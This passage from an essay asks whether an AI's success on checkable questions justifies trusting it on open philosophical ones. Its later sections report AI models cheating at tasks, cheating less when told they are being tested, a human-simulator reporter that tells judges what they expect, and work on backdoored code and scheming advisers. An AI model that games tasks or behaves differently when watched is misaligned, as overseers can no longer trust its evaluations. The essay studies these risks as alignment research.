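These results show that some intuitions are stable, but not that they are accurate. If all humans shared the same mistaken idea of knowledge, Machery and colleagues would have found the same agreement. Machery himself is sceptical about many philosophical examples because they separate features that normally go together, and habits of judgement that work when the features coincide may fail when they don't. In the stopped clock example, for instance, the good reason for the belief has nothing to do with why the belief is true. Irikefe replies that our abilities should cope with rare combinations of ordinary events, much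 as an ordinary chess player can understand an unfamiliar move. Irikefe also accepts that experiments must decide whether a given example produces reliable judgements.

Even if Irikefe is right, designers would gain only a little. Newcomb's predictor, teletransporters, zombies and enormous populations whose lives are barely worth living aren't mundane, so the theory of the instrument stops applying at about the point where philosophers start to disagree most.

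### Eclipses and cures

Philosophers have also asked how an ordinary person could calibrate an expert. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone who isn't a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson who must choose between two experts who disagree. It seems the layperson can't check whether their past answers were right without already being an expert.

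Goldman's solution is that a layperson may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it at another. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2001 only someone with special training could say whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, laypeople can infer that the person has some knowledge or method that they lack, without understanding what it is. They can infer the same about a mechanic who repairs cars that nobody else could fix.

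Such questions have many possible answers, so guesses are unlikely to be right. If three years each had one eclipse, someone who picked a day at random in each year would get all three right about once in 49 million attempts. A doctor likewise must choose among tens of thousands of medicines. By contrast, about one in a thousand people who answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will get them all right.

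Laypeople who have found a few real experts can use them to find others. People the experts have trained probably share some of their knowledge, and the experts can also say which of their colleagues are good. Goldman doesn't claim that this will always help. For example, a juror who hears two expert witnesses can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each has been right.

Most open philosophical questions have no equivalent of the day of the eclipse, when anyone can see whether the prediction was right, but another of Goldman's distinctions shows what laypeople could still check. He separates a field's primary questions, which its researchers mainly want to answer, from its secondary questions, which are about the existing evidence and arguments and what leading researchers think of them. A philosopher or a machine could have an excellent record on secondary questions, such as how causal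 decision theorists reply to the charge that they end up with less money in Newcomb's problem. Goldman says we might call such a person an expert in a weak sense. An expert in the strong sense must also be right about the primary questions, and someone could know all the arguments about Newcomb's problem and still make the wrong choice.

### Moral experts

Sarah McGrath argues that moral expertise has no independent check of the kind that eclipses provide. When two weather forecasters disagree, we can wait and see whether it rains, but no later event will settle a disagreement about whether it is wrong to eat meat. We can decide which person has better moral judgement only by using our own, which is itself in dispute.

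In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath raises a related problem for realists, who think that moral questions have objectively true answers. If they do, we might expect some people to be better than others at finding them, and the rest of us to rely on those people as we rely on doctors. Yet it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because an expert says so. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers the explanation that it is odd to defer to someone who is no better placed than you are. This fits with the lack of a check on moral expertise, because even if some people may be much better placed, we have little choice but to treat them as equals if we can't tell who they are.

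History offers a limited check on whose moral judgement to trust. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery, when most of their neighbours accepted it. Almost everyone now agrees with them, so perhaps we should give extra weight to people who were ahead of their time in this way. But an eclipse tests a prediction independently of anyone's opinion, and the change in opinion about slavery doesn't test the protest in that way. We think the four were right because we share their moral judgement, and a society that had come to approve of slavery would have counted the protest against them. A record of this kind is persuasive if we are confident of today's verdict, as we surely are about slavery, but it can't help us with questions on which opinion hasn't settled.

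*The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) suggests, half jokingly, that we could check experts in one subject by their record in another. We would find economists who believed that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, back when this was a fringe view, and follow their advice on investments. They were good at picking out the truth from competing claims in one field, so they might be good at it in another. But some people simply like fringe views and would pass this test too, so we would also need to know how many false fringe views each economist had accepted. Even an economist with a perfect record on archaeology might have no special gift for economics, so the record is useful only if the archaeological questions are a fair stand-in for the economic ones.

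### Surrogate signals

Physicists argued bitterly about such stand-ins in the 1970s. In 1969 Joseph Weber, of the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detectors were large aluminium bars that were supposed to vibrate when a wave passed. Other physicists built similar bars and found nothing, but nobody knew how many waves a good detector should find.

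In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed many of the physicists, described their difficulty. We need to know whether a detector gives the right result to know whether it works, but we need a working detector to know what the right result is. Collins called this the experimenters' regress, and it is nearly the same as Chisholm's circle, applied to laboratory instruments.

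Weber's critics tried to solve this problem by calibration. They sent electrical pulses of known energy into the bars and found that their method of analysing the data detected the pulses much better than Weber's did. Collins calls such a pulse a surrogate signal, because it stands in for the signal the instrument is meant to detect. Weber replied that real waves might have a different shape, and that his method might be better at detecting them. Collins thinks the physicists could not rule this out by experiment alone. Anyone who calibrates with a surrogate must assume that it affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the real signal would, and he thinks the physicists settled on that assumption partly through negotiation.

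The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed in a 1994 exchange with Collins, arguing that calibration is usually much less controversial. You can check an instrument that measures wavelengths of light by pointing it at glowing hydrogen, whose wavelengths are known, and nobody doubts that light from another source will affect it in the same way. Weber's case was unusual, and even there his critics didn't rely only on pulses. They analysed their own data by his preferred method as well as theirs, and found no waves. They also found that a mistake in his computer program had produced some of his results. Weber had also reported that his detector and another group's had picked up signals at the same moments, but the recordings he compared were made about four hours apart, because the groups had labelled them in different time zones.

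Franklin seems to have the stronger argument about Weber, whose claims hardly any physicist now accepts. *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* also argues that close attention to how physicists work can keep us from accepting strong social constructivism, the view that social forces largely decide what scientists believe. But most of Franklin's evidence comes from what the critics found independently of the pulses. Collins can still say that success with a surrogate signal isn't enough unless we have some reason to think the real signal is like it.

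Physicists later had such a reason. In 2010 a few members of the LIGO project, which used lasers to search for gravitational waves, secretly added a fake signal to its detectors. Their colleagues found the signal and prepared a paper about it before learning it was fake. The fake was a good surrogate because physicists could by then use Einstein's theory to calculate the shape of the wave that colliding stars or black holes would produce. Philosophers have no theory that predicts what a correct answer to an open question will be like.

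### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists meet a similar problem when they test chemicals on animals. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls it the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). We can learn from rats whether a chemical is dangerous to people only if rats and people respond to it in similar ways. But to find out whether they do, we seem to need to know how people respond, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need to test rats.

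Steel's way out is to compare rats and people at a few well-chosen points instead of comparing the final results. He calls this comparative process tracing, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Work out in the animal how the chemical produces its effect, stage by stage.
2. Identify the stages at which animals and people are most likely to differ.
3. Compare animals and people at those stages, and preferably at the latest ones. A difference at an early stage matters only if it makes a difference later, so a late comparison can cover several earlier stages at once.

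He illustrates this with aflatoxin B1, a poison from a mould that grows on peanuts and maize. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice, so toxicologists had to decide which animal was the better guide to its effects on people. Liver enzymes turn the poison into a compound that damages DNA. Mice have another enzyme that quickly makes this compound harmless, but rats and people are much less able to neutralise it. Researchers could learn this from liver tissue and traces of damaged DNA, without causing cancer in anyone. They needed to know something about people first, but much less than they hoped to learn.

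The method has limits. Scientists often don't know the mechanism well enough to divide it into stages. And if the chemical can also cause harm by a route that bypasses the stage they examine, they may find no difference at that stage and still be wrong about the result.

Steel's procedure is also a good answer to Cummins, because it shows how partial knowledge of the target can be enough. It is harder to apply to philosophical judgement, where the nearest thing to a late stage would be the argument that leads directly to the verdict. Designers could examine whether a machine that does well on checkable questions uses the same kinds of step on open ones, for example whether it still looks for counterexamples before accepting a principle. But the argument a machine writes down may not be what produced its answer. The comparison would also miss errors that come from a machine's starting intuitions,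 since two machines can begin from different intuitions and still take all the same kinds of step.

### When a good record supports trust elsewhere

A source's success on known cases gives us good reason to trust it on new ones when the following conditions hold:

- We know the answers to the test cases from something other than the source, and this other thing could have contradicted it. It needn't have passed a test of its own, or nobody could ever have an eye test.
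- The source was unlikely to do so well by luck.
- We have a reason to think that it works in the same way on the new cases, from a theory of how it works or from comparing the two kinds of case where they are most likely to differ.
- Its answers on the new cases don't change with things that should make no difference, as the discs of stars would with smoke on the lens.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the source works in the same way. Let *a* be a machine's accuracy on checkable yes-or-no questions, *s* the probability that this accuracy carries over to open ones, and *g* its accuracy on the open ones if it doesn't. The designers should then expect the machine to be right about open questions at a rate of

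*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

If the machine gets 95 per cent of the checkable questions right, has a 60 per cent chance of being equally good at the open ones, and would otherwise be guessing, the result is 0.57 + 0.20, or 77 per cent. A perfect score on the checkable questions would raise the result only to 80 per cent. If the score stayed at 95 per cent but better evidence that the accuracy carries over raised *s* from 60 to 90 per cent, the result would be about 91 per cent.

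It may also be too optimistic to assume that the machine would guess at random if its skill failed to carry over to open questions. Galileo's telescope made every star look too big, and a machine could err just as consistently in one direction. If it would be right about only 20 per cent of open questions in that case, the designers' 77 per cent would fall to 65, and no number of additional checkable questions would raise it above 68.

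## Choosing AI reasoners by their success on checkable questions

In a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman proposed a way to make success on checkable questions the strongest possible evidence of reliability on open ones. The checkable questions would serve as a proxy domain, a set of questions with known answers that designers use to estimate how reliable a reasoner is where nobody can check its answers. Shulman wants to use them to pick rules of reasoning, rather than just the machine with the best score, because a good rule may be useful in many subjects.

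### Rules that do well where the answers are known

Shulman starts from misleading journalism. A newspaper article can contain nothing but true sentences and still leave its readers believing something false. Whether it misleads them may look like a matter of opinion. But you can ask readers questions with definite answers, such as what government statistics show about wheat production in Iowa, and see whether the article made their answers worse. Known answers can then discipline a judgement that nobody could check directly. He would extend this idea to philosophy roughly as follows:

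1. Write down rules of good reasoning in ordinary language.
2. Train AIs to follow them.
3. Measure how AIs that follow different rules perform on questions whose answers people know.
4. Choose the rules that do best, and keep the set as small and simple as possible.
5. Train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until it fails.
6. See whether reasoning by these rules could have predicted later discoveries from older data, for example quantum mechanics from what people knew in 1900.
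7. Apply the rules to harder topics, including philosophy.

For the training, Shulman points to Anthropic's constitutional AI method. People write principles, such as that the AI should not lie, and a model, instead of a person, judges which of two responses fits a principle better. Developers could do the same with principles of reasoning. Shulman's examples include asking whether you would accept an argument if it favoured the other side, and stating your hypothesis before you look at the data.

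Rules like these can make a big difference. Shulman says that only about half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate, largely because researchers decide what to report after seeing their results. Some journals now offer Registered Reports, in which they accept a study based on its plan and promise to publish the results whatever they are. These studies seem to replicate about as often as they should. Scientists could adopt this rule without knowing which of their hypotheses were true, and designers would like to adopt rules for philosophy without knowing which philosophical views are true.

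The set of rules has to be small because a large enough set could pass any test by listing the answers. Shulman imagines a petabyte of instructions for what to do in each situation. They would be no help with a new question. A rule written to favour a particular conclusion would also be easier to hide among ten thousand others than among ten.

The deception test has a precedent in programming. Researchers at Redwood Research had GPT-4 try to write programs with hidden backdoors, and tested ways of getting working code from it without letting the backdoors through. They made some progress. Shulman's ideal is a set of rules under which even a superintelligent AI couldn't deceive us but an honest one could still tell us the truth.

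In the 2026 guest essay that proposed the escalating ladder, Bentham's Bulldog calls this "the Carl plan" and makes it a contest among several superintelligent AIs, which developers train with different "epistemic constitutions". The constitutions might differ in how much weight they give intuitions, and in whether they favour judgements about particular cases or simple general principles, even ones that fit the data less well. The AIs compete in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and people then ask the winner their philosophical questions. People could also combine the views of several of the best AIs to reduce the effect of any one constitution's quirks.

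Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which credits Shulman with many of its ideas, develops the forecasting part in more detail. Forecasts that come due within a year would serve as a "lab". Researchers would tell different AIs to use different strategies, check that they did, and see which strategies led to accurate forecasts. They would then apply the lessons to forecasts for later years, for which they have no results to train on. The post recommends lessons that people can understand, such as that arguments from analogy tend to work badly, over something like a 100,000-word prompt that works for no reason anyone can see. A designer can at least think about whether the lesson about analogies applies to ethics, but would hardly know how to start doing that for the prompt.

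### What has to be true for the plan to work

The winner's record gives designers good reason to trust its answers to open questions only if three claims are true:

- The methods that work best on checkable questions also work best on open ones.
- The winning AI keeps using its method when nobody can check the result.
- Results on checkable questions distinguish AIs with good methods from AIs that only seem to have them.

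### Whether the same methods work in philosophy

Some methods surely work in both philosophy and subjects with checkable answers. For example, a fallacy is as much a mistake in ethics as in chemistry. Carlsmith suggests that much of philosophy may be an extension of clear thinking in general, combined with logic, attention to the facts, and habits, such as preferring simple theories, that have worked well in subjects with more objective answers.

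Many disputes that seem to be about values also depend on claims that better reasoning could show to be false. Shulman mentions people who argued that women shouldn't be allowed into certain professions because women didn't want to enter them. If that had been true, there would have been no need to keep them out. The divine right of kings likewise depended on the claim that God had given monarchs a mandate. When asked for a present-day controversy that AI might resolve this way, Shulman was reluctant to name one because any example would offend somebody.

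A reader commenting on the guest essay at Forethought points out that some stars have passed beyond the edge of the observable universe, and nobody will ever see them again. We are still confident that they exist, because well-tested physics explains why their light can't reach us and gives us no reason to think that our position is special. The reader says that ethics is no different. But the same physical theory covers the stars we can see and the ones we can't, and it explains what changes at the edge. We have no accepted theory that covers both the orbits of planets and how much a chicken's pain matters, so the example supports the plan only if somebody can find one.

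Bentham's Bulldog raises the most serious objection, which is that getting the right answer in philosophy may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Suppose an AI with one constitution prefers simple principles even when they seem wrong about particular cases, while an AI with another lets judgements about cases overrule simple principles. The first AI might well do better in physics, where the truth has often been very hard to believe. If designers choose it for that reason and then ask whether the enormous population is better than the small, happy one, it is likely to say yes, because the principle that only total welfare matters is simple.

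The contest in physics would then have largely decided a central dispute in population ethics. A defender of the losing constitution could reply that our intuitions about particles are poor because our ancestors never had to deal with them, but that intuitions about cases may be the only evidence we have about ethics. If that is right, a method that deserves to win in physics should be rejected in ethics, but we could not tell from the scores whether it is right.

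The essay replies that training a superintelligence might produce intuitions that are accurate in general. Human intuitions often go wrong because of familiar biases, such as our inability to picture large numbers, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't have these. Training could help with any bias that also causes mistakes on checkable questions. But two AIs without such biases could still disagree about whether equality matters for its own sake, and it is hard to think of a checkable question that either would get wrong as a result.

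Bentham's Bulldog also says that this plan gets us about as close as we can get, and that if it fails, it is hard to see how we could be assured of the right answers. A commenter at Forethought questions this, because if checkable and uncheckable subjects differ in ways that matter, we can try to work out how and adjust for the differences. Bentham's Bulldog suggests also requiring the AIs to give the right answers to uncheckable questions about which we are already confident. The commenter thinks that is better, but wants more: "Epistemology is about more than extrapolating from labeled examples." The commenter says we can also ask whether the rules an AI follows are plausible in their own right. One could call plausible rules "right answers" too, but the commenter suspects that this would dodge the question of how we should decide which answers are right.

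The commenter's suggestion is sensible, and people already choose rules in this way. For example, it seems right, before anyone has tested the rule, that you should accept an argument only if you would accept it when it helped your opponents. Designers could use such judgements to reject a constitution that won the contest by following a rule that made no sense in ethics. But people disagree about how far simple principles should override intuitions partly because they find different answers plausible, so these judgements would help designers least in choosing between the two constitutions in the example.

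Carlsmith explains why philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other subjects in which feedback is scarce. We can't yet check a forecast about ten years from now, but we can grade older and shorter-term forecasts. We can't safely test an argument that a powerful AI is harmless by releasing the AI, but we can see how similar arguments fared for less dangerous systems. In philosophy, and especially in ethics, he says, we never get empirical feedback of this kind. Even if opinion converges, the consensus may still be wrong.

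### A model that answers as its judges would

Even if the same methods are best for checkable and uncheckable subjects, an AI might use a good method on checkable questions and a different one elsewhere. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how this could happen without anyone intending it.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI that operates a complicated vault to protect a diamond. A prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans by looking at the predicted pictures. But some plans would tamper with the camera so that it kept showing the diamond after a thief had taken it. To predict that picture, the model must in some sense know about the tampering. So the designers train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can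 train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts the prediction model's conclusions into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person who saw the pictures would believe and reports that. People are right in the training cases, so the two reporters give the same answers, and training on those cases gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. They differ only when a plan is clever enough to fool people, in which case the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

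A human simulator could do very well in Shulman's contest. It would answer arithmetic and logic questions correctly, because competent judges know the answers. If asked about the chicken, it would say whatever its judges would conclude after thinking about it.

Philosophy may be a harder case than the vault. Christiano and colleagues chose questions they describe as "not philosophically fraught", and the prediction model has to represent the diamond to make its predictions. A model that learns to predict text has to represent what people say about chickens, but it is much less clear that it has to represent how much a chicken's pain really matters, so a direct translator may have nothing to translate. Shulman hopes that researchers will be able to look inside networks trained to make accurate predictions and find out which claims the networks represent as true. This seems most promising for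 claims that affect predictions, which many open philosophical claims do not.

Carlsmith separates an AI's capability to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection from its disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default, although perhaps later than we would like. A superintelligence would know how people would extend their ethics to a new case but might not care, so he thinks disposition is the main challenge. A contest on checkable questions provides better evidence of capability than of disposition, because success shows only that a model can reason well when somebody will mark the result. Shulman sets the problem of disposition aside, since he describes what the rules could achieve "if we've solved these other alignment issues".

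Some recent models behave differently when they are told that they are being tested. In a quick and tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of its attempts at a task that made cheating possible. When the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it.

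Anthropic reports a related finding about Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal state concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

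These findings are about cheating and safety audits, not philosophy. But a model in Shulman's contest could treat the test questions differently without being told it was being tested, because any competent model can distinguish a question about prime numbers from one about the moral importance of pigs. If it had learned to answer the first kind carefully and the second kind in ways that please people, disguising the test wouldn't remove that difference.

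Shulman's emphasis on rules gives him a partial answer. Designers can often check whether a model has followed a rule even if they can't check its conclusion. For example, whether the question is about taxes or chickens, they can see if the model considered how the argument would look with the interested parties reversed. This works best for definite rules. A model that had to give simplicity "appropriate weight" could follow the rule and still reach whatever conclusion its judges would like.

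The deception test is also useful, but mostly on checkable questions. Forethought proposes that one team make AIs as subtly misleading as possible about forecasts that can soon be checked, while another team observes whether people who take the AIs' advice notice. If people end up with terrible forecasts, we should assume that a scheming AI could mislead them about more distant events too. The experiment requires finding out later which forecasts were wrong, and nobody could score an attempt to spread a philosophical falsehood that way.

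Designers could try a version that needs no answer key, in which one AI argues that the enormous population is better, another argues that it isn't, and both have to follow the rules. If both produced arguments that passed every check, the rules would be too weak to settle the question. If only one AI succeeded, that would be some evidence for its conclusion, unless the rules had favoured that conclusion from the start.

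### Results that tell candidates apart

Suppose designers have two candidate reasoners. One is a truth-tracker, meaning it aims at the correct answer whatever its judges believe. The other is a human simulator. The designers don't know which is which, so each is equally likely to be the truth-tracker. They give each candidate 1,000 checkable questions, and both get 980 right.

If a truth-tracker and a human simulator both have a 98 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, this result is equally likely from either. The odds therefore stay even, and another 100,000 questions of the same kind wouldn't change them. The designers would know each candidate's accuracy on such questions very precisely, but they still wouldn't know which one to ask about the chicken.

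Mistakes in a test's answer key can lead us to choose the wrong reasoner. Suppose the judges got 10 of the 1,000 answers wrong. A perfect truth-tracker would score 990, while a perfect human simulator would score 1,000 because it would make the same mistakes as the judges. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about training, where any human mistake in the data gives the simulator an advantage.

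To tell the two apart, designers need questions that the judges would get wrong, or that nobody could settle until later. Suppose they find 20, and that a truth-tracker has an 80 per cent chance of getting each one right while a human simulator has a 55 per cent chance. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the truth-tracker by 0.80/0.55, or about 1.45. Each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.20/0.45, or about 0.44. A candidate that gets 16 right and 4 wrong therefore changes the odds by a factor of

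(0.80/0.55)^16 × (0.20/0.45)^4 ≈ 15.7

The odds that it is the truth-tracker are now about 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. If it had got only 13 right, the result would have favoured the human simulator by about 2 to 1. Designers can therefore learn more from twenty well-chosen questions than from any number of questions on which both candidates do equally well.

Shulman's test with data from 1900 is one way to find such questions. For example, Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had moved, and most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century. A model trained only on text written up to 1930 that imitated geologists of the time would answer that the continents do not move. A model that weighed the evidence better might disagree. But if the models had been trained on modern textbooks, the human simulator could just repeat the modern answer.

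So researchers would need capable models trained only on old material. Forethought would like some models with no data from the past three years, others with none from the past 30, and perhaps some with none from the past 300. Even the easiest of these is difficult, because websites change their articles after publication, so a page dated 2021 may contain information from 2022. One team avoided this problem by using only a few sites with dates it could trust, which excluded most of the web. Too little text survives from earlier centuries to train a capable model, so researchers would have to add AI-generated text. The models used to generate it would have been trained on recent data, and some of that information might end up in the text.

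We also have only one history to test with. Shulman points out that training a model to predict quantum mechanics correctly makes nuclear weapons easier for it to predict, because the training has revealed part of the answer. Predictions about the lives of millions of separate people would provide much more independent data than predictions about science and the world economy. The same problem affects the 20 questions. Suppose they fall into five groups of four, and a candidate that gets one question in a group right gets them all right. Sixteen correct answers then amount to four successes out of five, and favour the truth-tracker by only about 2 to 1.

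The number of candidates matters too. Suppose designers try 100 constitutions, of which one produces a truth-tracker and 99 produce human simulators. About two of the simulators will get 16 or more of the 20 questions right by luck. Even if the questions are independent, a candidate that gets exactly 16 right has only about a 14 per cent chance of being the truth-tracker (odds of 15.7 to 99). Choosing among many candidates therefore takes many more discriminating questions than comparing two, and the supply of such questions is limited.

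A third kind of candidate tracks the truth about continents and particles but says what its judges would say about ethics. It would have the same 80 per cent chance of answering each of the 20 questions correctly as a reasoner that tracked the truth about everything, so the test would not change the odds between the two. To separate them, designers would need philosophical questions that their judges had got wrong and that somebody had since settled. A few exist, such as whether Frege's foundations for arithmetic were consistent, but they are mostly questions of logic, on which the third candidate might also do well.

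### A limit from learning theory

Computer scientists have a theorem about how badly a model can do when people use it on a different kind of problem from the one they tested it on. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider yes-or-no classifiers such as spam filters. A company may have plenty of labelled email from its current users (the source domain) and want a filter for a new user who gets different email (the target domain). For every model in a given class, they prove that

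target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

A further term accounts for sampling error and shrinks as the samples get larger. For philosophy, the checkable questions would be the source and the open questions would be the target, as long as the questions have correct answers and we can put them in yes-or-no form.

Two models in the class may disagree with each other at different rates on checkable questions and on open ones. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these two rates for any pair of models. The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest sum of error on checkable questions and error on open ones that any single model in the class can reach. If a model is wrong about 2 per cent of the checkable questions, the largest gap is 10 percentage points and λ is 3 per cent, the model can be wrong about at most 15 per cent of the open questions. If λ is 40 per cent instead, the limit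 rises to 52 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent error expected from tossing a coin.

Designers could estimate the divergence without knowing the answers to any open questions, by measuring how often models disagree. Suppose the class includes both the truth-tracker and the human simulator, and that these disagree about 2 per cent of the checkable questions and 40 per cent of the open ones. Half the divergence is then at least 38 percentage points. Even if λ is zero, the theorem can't guarantee that a model with a 2 per cent error on checkable questions will be wrong about fewer than 40 per cent of the open ones. The model might still do much better, because the theorem only sets an upper limit on its error.

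The designers can't estimate λ this way. Suppose every model in the class gives nearly the same answers to the open questions. Then λ may be only a few per cent if nearly all those answers are correct, but it will be over 90 per cent if nearly all are wrong. The questions, the models' answers and the scores on checkable questions would be the same in either case, so the designers couldn't tell which case they were in without knowing some of the correct answers to the open questions. Ben-David and colleagues say that we would need labelled examples from the target to estimate λ, and that if we had enough of them we wouldn't need to adapt a model from the source. Biologists who test chemicals on rats face a similar circularity.

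Choosing a different class of models doesn't remove the difficulty. A wide class probably contains a model that does well on both checkable and open questions, which keeps λ low. It also contains models that agree on the checkable questions and disagree on the open ones, which makes the divergence high. Designers can reduce the divergence by narrowing the class, for example with Shulman's small set of rules. But if the rules exclude every model that is right about open questions, λ will be high, and the remaining models may all give the same wrong answers.

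Ben-David and colleagues tested the ideas behind the theorem on Amazon reviews. They trained classifiers on reviews of one kind of product, such as books, and then used them to judge whether reviews of clothes were favourable. The classifiers made more mistakes when the two kinds of review were less alike. The researchers could safely treat λ as negligible because praise and complaint use many of the same words whatever the product. Customers had also given star ratings, so anyone who doubted this could check it. Nobody has rated the answers to open philosophical questions in a way that all sides accept.

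## Experiments on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

Mathematics is probably the best proxy domain, because a computer can check a proof step by step, and AI is now extremely good at it. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and included a version in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, from the company Axiom Math in the same month, describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. The work took 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

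A computer-checked proof is better evidence that an AI tracks the truth than a good mark from a mathematician. A human simulator would tend to repeat errors that mathematicians had missed, and the checker would reject proofs containing them. So these systems seem to track the truth in mathematics. Several teams have run experiments that bear on whether this skill carries over to tasks that are harder to check.

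### Open-ended research

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and how well it does on open-ended ones. Its main evidence is an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The experimenters gave an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for computing, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

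The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed much the same ideas as the authors. They then dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half the credit unspent. A second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

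The agents also had other AIs review their drafts. In dozens of rounds of revision, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. This gives some support to the hope that machines, like people, can recognise good work before they can produce it, which the escalating ladder depends on. But recognising the faults didn't help these agents much; they mostly responded by adding caveats.

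Kirgis and colleagues relied on experts' judgments of only two papers, and the experts knew that an AI had written them. Showing that the chasm is growing would require repeating the experiment with newer models, as the team plans to do. The questions also weren't open in the philosophical sense, since anyone who doubted a result could rerun the experiment behind it. Still, if agents do badly on questions that experiments can partly settle, we shouldn't assume that they do well on questions that no experiment can settle. But some of the failures were in managing time and money, and philosophy needs no computing budget or six-day plan.

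### Training a model only on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 reasoning models and found that many of those that did well in mathematics had improved little or got worse in other areas. To find out why, they trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, using only those with correct final answers. In reinforcement learning, it tried the problems itself and received a reward when its final answer was correct.

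They tested the results on four sets of mathematical problems, four other tests of reasoning (in science, medicine, programming and planning), and four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
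| Imitated worked solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The two trained models are only 4 points apart in mathematics but 32 points apart on the last group of tests. A designer who had seen only the mathematics scores would have thought the models about equally good, and would have done better to ask how each had learned mathematics.

The success of reinforcement learning looks less impressive in detail. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing a model's average percentage improvement on other tests by its average percentage improvement in mathematics. On tests that need little reasoning, the model trained with reinforcement learning has a transfer figure of 29 per cent. But nearly nine tenths of its improvement on these tests comes from the conversation test, where its score rose from 10 to 28.2. The other three scores rose by 14,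 9 and 1 per cent of their starting values, and without the conversation test the transfer figure would be about 5 per cent. The model may have started at 10 per cent because it gave its answers in the wrong form, in which case it could have improved a lot without reasoning any better.

The researchers also compared the models' internal states before and after training. Reinforcement learning changed them less than imitation did. It mainly changed how readily the model used logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation changed its use of many words that had little to do with the task. So some of the apparent transfer may be due to reinforcement learning doing less damage to abilities the model already had.

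All twelve tests have answer keys, so the experiment measures whether answers are correct. It shows that training on one kind of checkable question can improve performance on others, but it can't show the same for open questions. A designer could still use the results to help choose between two machines with similar scores, since one that learned by imitation is more likely to do worse outside the subject it practised.

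### Weak supervisors and strong students

Researchers had earlier tested whether a model could outperform the teacher it learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that a weak model supervising a strong one could stand in for people supervising machines more capable than themselves. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and on language tasks GPT-4 often performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

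Burns's team measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the supervisor is 60 per cent accurate, the student 81 per cent and the ceiling 90 per cent, the student has recovered 21 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, or 70 per cent of the gap.

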